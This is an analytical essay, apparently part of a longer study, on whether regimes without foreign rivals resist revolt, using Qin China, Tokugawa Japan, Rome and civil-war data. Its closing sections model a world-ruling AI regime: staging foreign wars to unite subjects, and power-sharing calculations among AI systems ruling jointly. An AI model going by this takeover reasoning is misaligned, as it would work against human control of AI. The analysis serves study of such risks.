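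The hardest problem is that all these wars took place in a world of many states. In the data, unsponsored rebels are those whom no foreign government deliberately armed, but they could still benefit from the existence of other countries. RAND counted 14 insurgencies that sheltered in a country that didn't want them, and 5 of those had no external support at all. Under a government that ruled everywhere, those 5 groups would have had to hide at home.

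Foreign help also contributed to some rebel victories counted as unsponsored. Fearon and Laitin list three rebel wins in which changes in foreign support were not decisive: Cuba in 1959, Uganda in the 1980s, and East Timor in 1999. But they attribute the result in East Timor mainly to diplomatic pressure on Indonesia, which they did not count because it involved no weapons or aid. Connable and Libicki cite Cuba as a case in which the government suffered when its foreign sponsor cut off support at a bad moment. Regan's data list the United States as a supporter of Yoweri Museveni's rebels in Uganda, although Fearon and Laitin found no significant military help there. Three cases prove little, but they suggest that rebels without any outside help could succeed less often than any of these studies measured.

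Governments would also lose their foreign helpers, as Najibullah's did, which would help some rebels. Belgium, for example, helped Rwanda's government defeat Tutsi rebels in the 1960s.

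## What happened to regimes that had no strong outside rival?

No regime has ever ruled the whole Earth. The closest cases to a regime without outside rivals are states whose neighbours were too weak to sponsor a serious revolt, and states that kept foreigners out as a matter of policy. They only approximate an AI regime that ruled everywhere, because they all had a frontier to guard, and a beaten rebel could still try to escape by land or sea.

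If the loss of foreign sponsors removes a major cause of break-up, regimes without strong outside rivals should have lasted longer than others and been safest when rebels could not get foreign help. A regime that fell apart from within while no foreigner was arming or sheltering its opponents would count against the claim.

### Qin China

In 221 BCE the king of Qin, a state in the north-west of present-day China, finished conquering six rival kingdoms and took the title of First Emperor. His remaining neighbours, the Xiongnu nomads on the northern steppe and the Yue peoples of the south, could not match him in a full-scale war. He abolished the conquered thrones, sent out officials he could dismiss at will, moved thousands of wealthy families to his capital and melted down confiscated weapons. His empire resembled Machiavelli's description of the Ottoman kingdom, in which only the ruler had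 loyal followers of his own.

The First Emperor died in 210 BC. The next summer Chen Sheng and Wu Guang, two low-ranking officers, were leading 900 conscripts to the northern frontier when heavy rain stopped them. Sima Qian, who wrote the main history of the period about a century later, says the penalty for lateness was death, so they thought they might as well rebel. (Qin statutes found in 1975 set only fines for labourers who arrived late, so the story may exaggerate.) The two men announced that their leaders were the First Emperor's eldest son and a famous general of Chu, one of the conquered kingdoms. The prince was certainly dead and the general almost certainly was, so the rebels were using false pretenders, with no foreign court to sponsor them.

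Chen Sheng made himself king, and one of his armies came close to the Qin capital before the government drove it off by arming the convicts who were building the First Emperor's tomb. His own driver murdered him about six months after the rising began. The revolt no longer depended on him, because within about a year rebels had restored a king in each of the six conquered kingdoms. Xiang Liang, the son of that Chu general, found a grandson of a former Chu king working as a shepherd and put him on the throne. In 207 Xiang Liang's nephew, Xiang Yu, beat the main Qin army in the north. At court the eunuch Zhao Gao, who had already had the chief minister executed, drove the Second Emperor to suicide. The capital surrendered to another rebel, Liu Bang, a few weeks later. Xiang Yu then divided the empire into eighteen kingdoms, whose rulers soon began fighting each other. By 202 Liu Bang had reunited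 most of the empire and become the first emperor of the Han dynasty.

Sima Qian mentions no foreign power that armed or sheltered any of the rebels. The Xiongnu recovered their old pastures when Qin's frontier garrisons went home during the war, but he does not connect them with the revolt. The closest thing to foreign help came from two Yue chiefs in the south-east, who led their men to join a rebellious Qin magistrate named Wu Rui. Qin had already annexed their land, so they were rebels themselves. Sima Qian served the dynasty that Liu Bang founded and might have wanted to leave out a foreign ally. But he describes how the Xiongnu trapped Liu Bang near a northern town in 200 BCE and how the Han then paid them for peace, so he didn't generally hide such embarrassments.

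Foreigners did affect the outcome, because Qin had to guard against them. Sima Qian reports that 300,000 soldiers were stationed on the northern frontier, and the 900 conscripts who began the revolt were on their way there. The Cornish revolt against Henry VII similarly began with a tax to pay for defence against Scotland. Qin had also sent a large army to conquer the far south, and it never came back. One of its officers, Zhao Tuo, closed the mountain passes and made himself king around present-day Guangzhou. His breakaway kingdom, Nanyue, lasted until 111 BCE.

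The rebels had no foreign sponsor, but they could draw on loyalty to the six kingdoms that Qin had destroyed between 230 and 221 BC. The old royal and military families were still alive, and so were people who remembered serving them. Twelve years of rule by appointed officials had not replaced those loyalties. Qin is therefore strong evidence that a revolt can destroy an empire without a foreign sponsor, but weaker evidence about an empire that has ruled for several generations. A new AI regime would begin closer to Qin's position, because it would have only recently conquered the world's other states.

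### A Chinese rebel with a sponsor

In 936 CE another Chinese general rebelled, this time with a powerful foreign state nearby. The Tang dynasty had collapsed in 907, and short-lived dynasties then ruled north China in quick succession. Beyond the frontier, the Khitan, a steppe people whose empire later took the name Liao, were growing stronger. *Frontier crossings from north China to Liao, c.900-1005* (Standen 1994) examines more than 200 cases of people who went over to them. In 932, for example, a city prefect took his town with him because he bore a grudge against the new regional commander, Shi Jingtang.

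The court had sent Shi to Taiyuan to defend the frontier, but it soon came to fear him more than the Khitan. According to Standen, the court was so afraid of governors making deals with the Khitan that it provoked the revolts it was trying to avoid. In 933 the governor of Xiazhou, in the north-west, died, and the court ordered his son to another post in case he joined the Khitan. The son rebelled, an imperial army failed to remove him, and the court had to let him succeed his father. The father had approached the Khitan earlier, but they had turned him down. In 936 the court ordered Shi to move too. He rebelled, and an imperial army surrounded Taiyuan.

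Shi offered the Khitan emperor, Taizong, sixteen prefectures along the frontier, including the area of present-day Beijing, and yearly payments of gold and silk. He also agreed to honour Taizong as his father, although Taizong was ten years younger. The Khitan army arrived that autumn, beat the besiegers and trapped them in their own camp. According to some sources, Zhao Dejun, a general whom the court had sent to relieve the camp, secretly asked Taizong to make him emperor instead. Taizong kept his bargain with Shi and made him emperor of a new dynasty, the Later Jin. The last Later Tang emperor killed himself.

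Shi would probably have lost without the Khitan, but generals had taken the same throne by revolt in 926 and 934 with no foreign help. In 934 the imperial army sent against the rebel, Li Congke, went over to him, so he did not need foreign troops. Two years later Shi won over several commanders with their units, but most of the army outside Taiyuan stayed loyal until the Khitan surrounded it.

Once Shi was emperor, the Khitan supported his government, and his opponents had no outside sponsor to turn to. Fan Yanguang, a governor who rebelled in 937, asked the Khitan for help. They refused and discussed with Shi how to deal with Fan, whose revolt ended in a pardon the following year. An Chongrong, who resented Shi's submission to the Khitan, rebelled in the winter of 941–942. He was defeated within weeks, and Shi's court sent his head to the Khitan. Standen thinks that losing the Khitan as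 possible allies limited what Shi's opponents could achieve. These rebels were governors, as Shi had been, in the same country and within six years of his revolt, so the comparison is fairly close. But they also faced an emperor whom the Khitan might rescue, and we can't tell whether they were hurt more by losing a possible sponsor or by Shi having one.

A sponsor near the frontier was dangerous to Shi's dynasty as well. His successor refused to call himself Taizong's subject, and war followed. Another governor invited the Khitan in, but their relief force failed to reach him and his son persuaded him to surrender. The Khitan took the capital around the beginning of 947, after the main Later Jin army surrendered. They tried to rule north China but left after about five months because of widespread revolts. They kept most of the sixteen prefectures, which later Chinese dynasties did not recover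 permanently until 1368. Their 1005 peace treaty with the Song dynasty, like the Roman-Persian treaty of 562, provided for the return of fugitives.

### Counting revolts in China and Europe

Qin and Shi Jingtang are both famous, but neither shows what usually happened. *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run* (Dincecco and Wang, 2018) compares lists of battles, sieges and revolts in Europe and China to explain why centuries of war helped to produce parliaments in Europe but not in China. The European list draws on the work of two military historians, and the Chinese one on a catalogue of wars from the Nanjing Military Academy.

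| 1000–1799 | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|
| Land conflicts | 856 | 1,468 |
| Average number of sovereign states | Nearly 85 | 1.5 |
| Most common kind of conflict | Between rival states (the vast majority) | Rebellion or civil war (over 65%) |
| Foreign threats | From several directions | Mostly steppe nomads (over 80% of external conflicts) |

The Chinese figures imply at least 950 rebellions and civil wars in eight hundred years, or more than one a year. Regional elites led more than 20 per cent of all the Chinese conflicts against the emperor, and another 30 per cent were mass revolts. Dincecco and Wang suggest that a large, centralised state had so many internal conflicts because the court could not easily watch officials in distant provinces, and because a single government gave discontented people everywhere the same target.

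They also think the elite can demand more when there are many states nearby. In their model, a ruler needs taxes for defence, and the elite can pay, bargain or move abroad. Where moving is easy and enemies threaten from several sides, the ruler gives the elite a share of power, such as seats in a parliament, to keep their loyalty. Where the elite have nowhere to go, the ruler can tax them without sharing power. So having no outside states may weaken a regime's subjects even if they never plan a revolt, because they can no longer threaten to leave.

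On this account, revolts in China tended to strengthen the state. The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) set up more than 500 garrisons, especially in areas with a record of rebellion, and those areas still have more government offices today. The Qing government ran out of money during the Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864) and asked local landowners for help. In return for their support, it enlarged the quotas for the schools that led to the civil service examinations. European elites had often demanded political rights in similar situations.

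The emperors still had reason to fear revolt. In the 1780s the Chinese government collected less than half a gram of gold per person in tax, against about 11 grams in England and 15 in the Dutch Republic. One explanation Dincecco and Wang cite is that the emperor couldn't supervise his tax collectors over such distances, so he kept taxes low to prevent their greed from starting rebellions.

The difference in kinds of conflict is partly a matter of definition. If one emperor had ruled all of Europe, the wars between England and France would have counted as civil wars. The share of internal conflicts is therefore a poor measure of whether subjects of a large empire were more rebellious, and the raw number of revolts is a better one. The categories also don't record foreign help. A revolt like Shi Jingtang's would probably be counted as a civil war, although a foreign army decided it. An average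 of 1.5 states also means that China was often divided. The Song dynasty bordered strong rivals throughout its existence, first the Khitan and later the Jurchen and the Mongols.

The Scholar's Stage's *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?* praises the data but doubts that categories developed for Western history fit China. That objection applies more to the explanation than to the counts, which suggest that revolt was common in a state with few neighbours, though very few revolts succeeded. In those eight centuries, rebels without known foreign sponsors brought down two ruling dynasties, the Mongol Yuan in 1368 and the Ming in 1644. The Ming case is less clear-cut, because years of war with the Manchus had weakened the dynasty, and the Manchus took Beijing from the rebels a few weeks later.

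### Old Kingdom Egypt

Egypt had fewer dangerous neighbours than China. Its Old Kingdom, the age of the great pyramids, lasted about five hundred years, from roughly 2700 to 2200 BCE. Its kings raided Nubia, Libya and the Levant and recruited Nubian soldiers, but no neighbour had a government or army of comparable size.

For a long time Egypt's kings appointed provincial governors and moved them around. Later many of the posts passed from father to son, and governors began to build their tombs in their own provinces instead of near the king's. They had in effect become what Machiavelli called barons. After the very long reign of Pepi II in the 2200s BC, reigns were short, royal building almost stopped, and governors increasingly acted as independent rulers. By about 2100 BC one family ruled the north from Herakleopolis and another ruled the south from Thebes. They fought for generations until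 Mentuhotep II of Thebes won, around 2050 BC.

Egyptologists disagree about how much to blame the governors, low Nile floods and a weak succession. No surviving evidence points to a foreign power arming or sheltering a governor. Later Egyptian texts describe Asiatics settling in the Nile delta, but as intruders who profited from the disorder. Much of the evidence comes from tombs in which governors praise themselves, so a gift from a foreign prince could easily have left no trace. But the governors controlled their own grain stores and soldiers and could pass them on to their sons, so it is hard to see why they would have needed a sponsor.

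### Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa family ruled Japan as shoguns, military governors in the emperor's name, from 1603 until the winter of 1867–1868. They let about 260 lords keep their own lands, taxes and samurai. To control the lords, the Tokugawa government, or shogunate, made each one spend part of his time in Edo (now Tokyo) and leave his wife and heir there permanently. It also took land from lords who displeased it.

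The shogunate also cut off potential foreign sponsors of revolt. In 1637 some 37,000 peasants and masterless samurai, many of them Christian, rebelled at Shimabara in the south-west. Officials suspected a link with the Catholic Portuguese, who traded at Nagasaki. At the shogunate's request, the Protestant Dutch sent a ship to fire on the rebels' castle. After killing nearly all the rebels, the shogunate expelled the Portuguese, and it executed most of the envoys they later sent from Macau to ask for trade to resume. It had already forbidden its subjects to travel abroad, and it now confined the Dutch to a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Some contact continued through Chinese merchants, Korea and the Ryukyu kingdom. The south-western domain of Satsuma controlled the kingdom and profited from its trade with China.

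For more than two centuries after Shimabara, no lord went to war with the shogunate. There were thousands of peasant protests, and a retired police official led a rising in Osaka during the famine of the 1830s, but none came close to overthrowing it. This is the best example in support of the claim that a regime is safer without outsiders. Holding hostages in Edo also helped, as did the generation of civil war before 1600, which had left the Tokugawa with far more land than anyone else. Peace began before the country closed and continued afterward, so we can't tell from it how much each of these contributed.

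In July 1853 an American naval squadron under Matthew Perry entered Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate gave way in 1854 and signed wider trade treaties in 1858 without the emperor's approval. The shogun had failed to keep the foreigners out, though his full title meant roughly "general who subdues the barbarians". His opponents rallied around the emperor and called for the foreigners to be expelled. The domain of Choshu, at the western end of the main island, fired on foreign ships in 1863, and the next year a British, French, Dutch and American fleet destroyed its coastal guns. British ships also bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, in 1863. Leaders in both domains concluded that they couldn't beat the foreigners and began buying foreign weapons.

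The domains of Satsuma and Choshu bought many of their arms from Thomas Glover, a Scottish merchant in Nagasaki. Japan's treaties allowed foreigners to sell arms only to the shogunate, and the shogun wrote to Queen Victoria asking her to stop the smuggling. In 1865 Satsuma lent its name so that Choshu could buy about 7,000 rifles. Most were Minié rifles, which were far more accurate than the muskets that many Japanese soldiers still carried. Glover also helped young men from both domains travel to Britain to study. In March 1866 Satsuma and Choshu agreed to work together against the shogunate.

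That summer the shogunate sent an army of at least 100,000 against Choshu, which had some 4,000 men. Choshu won, with 261 of its men killed. The rifles clearly mattered, but so did training. Choshu had drilled mixed units of samurai and commoners to spread out and take cover. Satsuma refused to take part in the attack, and many of the lords who did had little wish to fight. The shogun died during the campaign, which gave his successor, the last shogun, an excuse to stop it. The new shogun formally gave up his powers in November 1867. Satsuma and Choshu seized the imperial palace in January 1868 and beat his army outside Kyoto a few weeks later.

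No foreign government gave Satsuma or Choshu arms, troops or shelter. The British minister, Harry Parkes, sympathised with the emperor's side, but in February 1868 he persuaded the other Western diplomats to declare neutrality. According to *Collected Writings of Gordon Daniels*, if each foreign power had its own client in Japan, there was a risk of a long war, damage to British trade and new attacks on foreigners. The declaration did some harm to the shogunate, because the American minister held back an ironclad warship the shogunate had ordered and delivered it to the new government a year later. France had done more for the shogunate than Britain did for the rebels. It helped build a naval yard and sent officers to train the shogun's infantry, and a few of those officers kept fighting beside his last supporters in the far north.

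Historians have disagreed about how much Britain contributed to the Meiji Restoration. *The British Role in the Meiji Restoration* (2008) notes that foreign demands and warships made the conflict inside Japan more bitter, but that many earlier historians made much larger claims for Britain. Merchants sold weapons to several sides, and Romanchev (2024) points out that the Japanese used the many imported guns against one another, not against foreigners. Choshu could buy from merchants for cash. A sponsor would have given it more help, but it could not have had even this much in 1800.

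Without the foreigners' arrival, the shogunate probably would not have fallen when it did. Their arrival discredited the government, gave its opponents a cause and let two rich domains, Satsuma and Choshu, buy enough arms to match the shogunate's forces. But both domains already had their own armies and an old grievance, since their lords had been on the losing side in 1600, and both had repaired their finances in the decades before Perry came. If Japan had remained closed, they might have waited another generation or two for an opportunity, or never found one.

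### How much these cases can show

A regime can break up without a foreign sponsor. Qin's collapse is nearly enough to show this by itself, and the Old Kingdom's supports it. Rome, too, entered a century of civil strife in 133 BCE, thirteen years after it destroyed Carthage, its last great rival in the western Mediterranean. These cases don't settle whether sponsors make break-up more likely. Shi Jingtang's revolt suggests that they can, and the Tokugawa record suggests that shutting them out can help a regime hold together, if it also has other ways to control its lords.

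The cases are much less useful for estimating how long a regime without rivals would last. Qin lasted about 15 years, the Tokugawa shogunate 265 and the Old Kingdom about 500, an average of 260. The Parthian dynasty ruled for about 470 years and the Sasanian for about 425, both with Rome next door for most of that time, so the regimes without rivals don't appear to have lasted longer. But if each of the three had the same constant chance of ending every year (a hazard rate), three endings in 780 years would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an average life of anywhere from about 110 to 1,260 years. If sponsors account for about a third of rebel victories, as seems likely for the period since 1945, their absence would lengthen a regime's life by far too little to detect in so few cases.

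The choice of cases adds to the uncertainty. Historians remember Qin partly because it collapsed so fast and the Tokugawa partly because they kept the peace for so long. A fair sample would also include the many isolated kingdoms that left few records.

Perhaps a foreign power matters less for starting a break-up than for making it permanent, because it can hold the lost territory or protect the new state from reconquest. Most of Qin's empire reunited within four years, and Egypt reunited after a century or more. Japan never really divided, apart from a rebel government on its northern island that lasted a few months. But Shi Jingtang gave his foreign sponsor sixteen prefectures, and China lost most of them for over four centuries. Nanyue, protected by mountains, lasted about ninety years without foreign protection. The fifteen states that came out of the Soviet Union are still separate.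 No foreign army split them off, but all of them had seats in the United Nations within a year.

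## Does an outside enemy also hold a regime together?

A foreign ruler who arms a regime's rebels also gives its other subjects a reason to stand by it. If the regime lost every rival, it would lose both the foreign support for revolt and the fear that unites its subjects. It would become less stable if that fear had done more to hold it together than the sponsorship had done to pull it apart. Kautilya's king relies on this fear when he points to an external enemy to steady a disaffected minister. The Romans called it *metus hostilis*, fear of the enemy.

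### Sallust and the destruction of Carthage

Rome destroyed Carthage, a trading power in present-day Tunisia, in 146 BCE, at the end of their third war. About a century later Sallust, a retired politician who had commanded a legion for Julius Caesar, blamed Rome's civil strife on that victory. He wrote in *The War with Jugurtha* that the Senate and the people had governed together in moderation before 146, because "fear of the enemy preserved the good morals of the state". Once the fear had gone, he wrote, the nobles abused their position, the people abused their liberty, and the two parties tore the state apart.

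Koutroubas (1988), in *Metus Hostilis as a Factor of Roman History According to Sallust*, traces the idea that an outside enemy holds a regime together to Aristotle's *Politics* and calls it more Greek than Roman. Aristotle advises rulers to "invent terrors, and bring distant dangers near" so that citizens stay watchful. He also writes that a government with opposite interests can bring down a constitution if it is nearby, or distant but powerful. Athens overthrew oligarchies wherever it could, and Sparta did the same to democracies. Aristotle evidently thought that a rival could either bring a regime down or keep it alert, but he gave no rule for telling which would happen.

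The Greek historian Polybius compared the Athenians to a crew that obeys its captain in a storm and quarrels when the sea is calm. He thought Rome was better protected because its consuls, Senate and people worked together when threatened from abroad, and could block one another if peace and wealth later made one of them overbearing. By contrast, Paleo-Paz (2023), in *'Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean'*, argues that by the end of his career the Roman historian Sallust thought only an outside enemy could keep the two sides of Roman politics from fighting.

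According to Plutarch, writing some 250 years later, the senator Scipio Nasica opposed the destruction of Carthage because he wanted fear of it to curb the people "like a bridle". If Nasica gave this warning before Carthage fell in 146 BC, it would count as a successful prediction. But Rehman (2021), in *Metus Hostilis*, thinks later writers probably put the argument in Nasica's mouth, which would make it hindsight.

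### Did Rome's troubles begin in 146?

Sallust changed his account of when Rome's decline began. Paleo-Paz points out that in his first book the serious decline starts only when the general Sulla returns from the East, more than sixty years after Carthage fell. In the second it starts with the fall of Carthage, and in his last work, the *Histories*, the causes of conflict are present from the beginning. Much of the *Histories* is lost, but Augustine quotes the passage in *City of God*, written in the early fifth century CE. In it Sallust admits that the powerful had oppressed the plebs, or common people, "from the first", and that after expelling its kings Rome had fair government only while it was fighting the Etruscans and the exiled king Tarquin. Augustine also noticed that Sallust said the vices "increased" after Carthage fell, so they must have existed already.

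*Cycles of History*, a short conference paper, offers a way to reconcile these versions. It proposes that Sallust always believed Rome swung between faction and harmony, with harmony only when there was an enemy to fear, and that he idealised early Rome in his first book to make 146 a cleaner break. Earlier quarrels are consistent with such a cycle, but they should have died down whenever a dangerous enemy appeared, and the record on that is mixed. Sallust says that the war against Hannibal, the Carthaginian general who invaded Italy, ended them. But he also says, in the passage that Augustine quotes, that the plebs had walked out of the city partly because they had to pay for constant wars and serve in them. In 151 BCE, while Carthage still stood, the tribunes, the plebs' own magistrates, jailed both consuls in a dispute over conscription for Spain. War gave the plebs both a grievance and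 a bargaining position, since Rome could not fight without them.

Rome still had enemies after 146 BCE. In 105 BCE the Cimbri and Teutones, migrating peoples from the north, destroyed a Roman army at Arausio in southern Gaul, and ancient writers put the dead at 80,000. The Romans then elected one general, Marius, consul for five years in a row, which looks like unity under threat. In 88 BCE Mithridates, king of Pontus on the Black Sea, overran Roman Asia Minor and ordered a massacre of the Italians living there. Sulla held the command against him, but Marius's allies got the popular assembly to transfer it to Marius. Sulla marched his army on Rome to get it back, which no Roman general had done before. Romans feared Mithridates, but they fought each other over the profit and glory of defeating him.

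Sallust himself describes other causes. Generals shared the spoils of war with a few friends while ordinary people endured military service and poverty, and powerful neighbours drove soldiers' families off their land. Rehman adds that the plunder of Carthage and Corinth enriched the elite and revived old class hatreds. From 107 BCE Marius enlisted men with no property, who depended on their commander for land when they left the army, and later generals had the support of such soldiers. Victory removed Rome's rival and brought in the wealth at the same time, so we cannot cleanly separate their effects. The events of 88 BCE suggest that the armies mattered more. The evidence from Qin China has the same problem, because the conquest that removed its enemies also filled the empire with people who hated it.

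### Threat and unity in modern research

The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave the idea its modern form in a 1908 essay, arguing that conflict with outsiders makes a group more united and less tolerant of dissent. Complete victory can therefore harm a group by removing the pressure that kept its members united. In 1956 the American sociologist Lewis Coser turned Simmel's essay into a set of propositions and added that a threat unites a group that already has some basic agreement, but may break up one that doesn't. Arthur Stein's 1976 review of the research found broad support for the view that a threat unites a group only under certain conditions, including that the threat affects the whole group and that the group can do something about it.

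Imperial Russia met these conditions for a while. Strikes almost stopped when war broke out in 1914, and crowds cheered the tsar. He lost his throne in March 1917, after millions of casualties and with bread running short in the capital. Germany, whose threat had united Russians in 1914, then sponsored revolt by sending Lenin home from exile across its territory.

In *War and strong states, peace and weak states?*, Desch (1996) applied the idea to the years after the Cold War, which he thought might be a "threat trough". He expected some states to disintegrate and many others to stop growing or shrink a little. The political scientist Stephen Walt quotes Desch's reading of American history in his Foreign Policy column *The Case Against Peace* (2016). Desch argues that by 1850 no foreign power seriously threatened the United States, so old internal quarrels returned, and that the Civil War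 was partly a result. He calls the Cold War the "perfect" threat because it was serious enough to unite Americans but never became a major war.

The American case poses the same problem for Desch's argument as the Roman one, because victory both ended a threat and supplied something to quarrel about. The United States beat Mexico in 1848 and took a vast territory from it, and Congress then fought over whether to allow slavery there. Some politicians at the time did believe that fear of an enemy could unite the country. In April 1861, after seven states had seceded, Secretary of State William Seward suggested to Abraham Lincoln that a confrontation with Spain and France might reunite it. Lincoln ignored the idea, and a quarrel with Spain seems unlikely to have brought back states that had left over slavery.

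Yugoslavia fits Desch's argument better. Its leader, Tito, broke with Stalin in 1948, and for decades afterwards fear of a Soviet invasion was one of the few things its republics had in common. The country fell apart in 1991, after that fear had gone, though Tito's death and an economic crisis had already weakened it.

The European Union is a harder case for the theory. *Integrating under Threat*, published by E-International Relations, summarises a 2011 book in which Sebastian Rosato argued that weak Western European states built common institutions in response to Soviet power, and that the institutions would last only as long as the imbalance of power with the Soviet Union did. Since the Soviet Union collapsed, the members have created a shared currency and admitted sixteen more countries, and only Britain has left.

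If foreign threats had been holding many states together, a wave of new civil wars should have followed when those threats faded after 1991. Fearon and Laitin's count of new wars shows no such wave. The loss of superpower sponsors may have offset the loss of threats, but it's simpler to suppose that both effects were small.

### How long a rally lasts

Opinion polls measure a narrower kind of unity, the "rally 'round the flag" effect, in which a leader becomes more popular during a foreign crisis. Figures from Gallup, the American polling company, and the Levada Center, an independent Russian one, cover three of the largest rallies.

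| Leader and event | Approval before | Highest afterwards | Back near the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush, Gulf War, 1991 | 64% | 89% | Within a year |
| George W. Bush, attacks of 11 September 2001 | 51% | 90% | After about two years |
| Vladimir Putin, annexation of Crimea, 2014 | 65% | 89% | After more than four years |

Most rallies are much smaller. Bradley Lian and John Oneal examined 102 US uses of military force between 1950 and 1984 and found that the president's approval changed by about zero on average. Putin's rally lasted longest, perhaps because the confrontation with the West continued and state television reported it daily. Some Russians may also have hesitated to tell pollsters that they disapproved. The rally ended soon after his government announced a plan to raise the pension age. Even that rally lasted only four years, a short time in the life of a regime,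 and a country can remain divided under a popular leader.

Research on political divisions also casts doubt on the theory that an outside enemy holds a regime together. Rachel Myrick's 2021 study *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, summarised in *Why External Threats Rarely Create Bipartisan Unity*, drew on congressional speeches, polls and a survey experiment. She doubts that a new foreign threat will by itself bring the American parties together. In a US experiment described in *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility*, Nicholas Sambanis and Amber Hye-Yon Lee found that threat strengthened subjects' sense of being American, but mainly by making them more hostile to foreigners. That hostility could be enough to hold a regime together against an invader, but it would do little for a regime with no foreigners left.

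In *United We Stand?*, Belkin uses Syria in the 1970s and Georgia in the 1990s to argue that leaders who fear a coup sometimes start foreign conflicts to keep their armed forces divided. Desch predicts in *Civilian Control of the Military* that civilians lose some of their control over the army when there is little outside threat. Both arguments concern the people best placed to overthrow a regime, so whether the general public rallies behind it may be the wrong thing to measure.

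### How rivals make governments treat separatists

The lack of an outside rival has so far counted against the regime, but it could also help by making the regime less harsh. In *An External Security Theory of Secessionist Conflict*, the first chapter of *Secession and Security* (2017), the political scientist Ahsan Butt argues that governments decide how to treat separatists mainly by how secession would affect their security. The new state might become an enemy, and existing enemies would face a smaller opponent. A government that expects future war for either reason uses force while it still has the advantage. It uses more force if the separatists have foreign help, because that help makes them harder to beat and makes them look like traitors.

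Butt counts 163 secessionist movements, of which 75 (46 per cent) led to full-scale war. States used lighter coercion or none against the rest. Sweden let Norway go in 1905 because it did not expect an independent Norway to threaten it, and Czech leaders negotiated the Slovaks' departure without violence. Pakistan, whose eastern province had India on both sides, sent the army into Dhaka. India treated Kashmiri separatists, whom Pakistan armed, more harshly than separatists in Assam.

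If Butt is right, sponsors help to cause some of the revolts they support, because a government that fears a neighbour may attack its own people, who then take up arms. The estimate that sponsors account for about a third of rebel victories since 1945 leaves out this effect, since it covers only what happens once the fighting has started. A regime with no neighbours would have less reason to attack its people. It might rule more mildly, face fewer grievances, and let a troublesome province go.

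There are two reasons to doubt that a regime without outside rivals would be easier to break up. The first comes from Butt's main opponents, who think governments fight one group of separatists to deter the others. If so, states with many potential separatists should fight hardest, and a government of the whole Earth would have more of them than any state in history. Butt replies that 19 of the 33 states with several secessionist movements used violence at some times and not at others, which a fixed number of potential separatists can't explain. The second reason comes from Butt's own theory. A province that left a world regime would become the only foreign power on Earth, and the regime would have to consider how strong it might grow. Butt argues that Union leaders had a similar worry in the American Civil War, when they feared sharing North America with a rival state. Desch blames the same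 war on the lack of a foreign threat. Both could be right, since the lack of a foreign threat may have let the Union split, and a successful split would have created one.

### Rulers that are not human

Nobody has evidence about a regime run by AI, so we can only reason about whether it would need an outside enemy. The hostility to outsiders that Sambanis and Lee measured is a human reaction, and an AI system might have nothing like it. Its loyalty would depend on the goals its training had given it, and if those goals were stable, it would not need an enemy to stay loyal.

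The regime's human subjects would still tend to unite against an outside enemy. The regime could try to exploit this by staging a foreign war, as the superstates in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* do. But most of its subjects would see the AI regime itself as the obvious outsider. Their fear of it would then help the rebels by giving nations and parties that had long distrusted each other a reason to cooperate.

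Enemies also change which choices benefit allies, whatever the allies feel. The political theorist Ioannis Evrigenis calls cooperation of this kind "negative association" in *Fear of Enemies and Collective Action*. A profile of him, McNeil (2008), gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which worked together against Hitler and fell out once he was gone. The same logic could apply to AI systems that ruled jointly. Suppose that two of them each control half the Earth's resources, and that one could attack the other with a 70 per cent chance of taking everything, though the fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources. An attack is then worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent of the resources on average, which is better than the half it already has. If an outside power also had a 20 per cent chance of overrunning the weakened winner, the value of attacking would fall to 0.7 ×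 0.8 × 0.8, about 45 per cent, and the stronger system would do better by keeping the peace. The numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't require either system to be afraid.

The weaker system could also avoid the war by giving up a larger share, if it trusted the stronger one not to demand the rest later. Human factions in civil wars usually can't trust each other that far. AI systems might be able to if they could inspect one another's goals, and a regime made up of a single system with no factions would not face the problem.

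In a regime made up of several AI systems, the human population could act as the outside power. As long as people were strong enough to take advantage of a war among their rulers, the rulers would have a reason to stay united. That reason would weaken as the regime's control over people grew.

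## Would an AI regime covering the whole Earth be safe from sponsored revolt?

People argued about world government long before anyone argued about AI. Some expected it to fall apart by itself, while others feared it would last because nobody outside could undermine it.

### Human world states

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant expected a universal monarchy to fall apart. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he preferred a federation of free states to one power that had absorbed the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, he thought that "the laws progressively lose their impact as the government increases its range", and that a "soulless despotism" would finally lapse into anarchy. His ideal was a world republic of free and equal citizens, though he thought it impossible in present conditions. An AI regime would look more like the universal monarchy he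 feared. In 1979 the American scholar Kenneth Waltz warned that opposition to a world government might lead to endless civil wars. Neither man's argument depended on a foreign sponsor.

Kant's objection depends on distance and delegation. In his day an order took months to cross an ocean, and the officials who received it had their own interests. Dincecco and Wang blamed the same weakness for some of China's revolts. An AI regime could send an order anywhere on Earth in under a second, to officials that were copies of the system issuing it. Distance would hardly matter, but the regime would still depend on the copies doing what it wanted.

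George Orwell worried about a world of two or three great states. In a wartime letter quoted in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *You do not exist* (2024), he observed that even Hitler could not say that two and two made five, because ballistics required them to make four. In a world of superstates "unable to conquer one another", a ruler could say it, since the mistake would not lead to military defeat. Orwell predicted such a world again in an October 1945 essay, this time giving the atomic bomb as the reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he did not foresee what would happen if one of the superstates collapsed.

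A forbidden book in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* says a ruling group can lose power in four ways. An enemy conquers it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented middle group form, or it loses the confidence to rule. The American economist Bryan Caplan discusses the passage on the blog Econlib. The forbidden book's supposed author thinks the first danger has gone, because none of the three superstates can conquer another, and that the second is only theoretical, because people who have no "standards of comparison" never learn that they are oppressed. Citizens may not meet foreigners, and if they did they would find life much the same in all three superstates. The people of Oceania, the superstate where the story takes place, therefore see no alternative to their own government, although it has two powerful enemies. The government finds an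 imaginary foreign sponsor useful, so it spreads the story that its arch-traitor lives abroad on foreign pay.

Caplan thinks Orwell overlooked the most likely cause of collapse, a power struggle within the small group at the top, the Inner Party. He also doubts that Oceania's regime could have made its subjects as uniform as Orwell supposed, since seven decades of Soviet propaganda did not stop the Soviet Union from splitting along national lines. Both causes are internal and would still exist if Oceania ruled the world.

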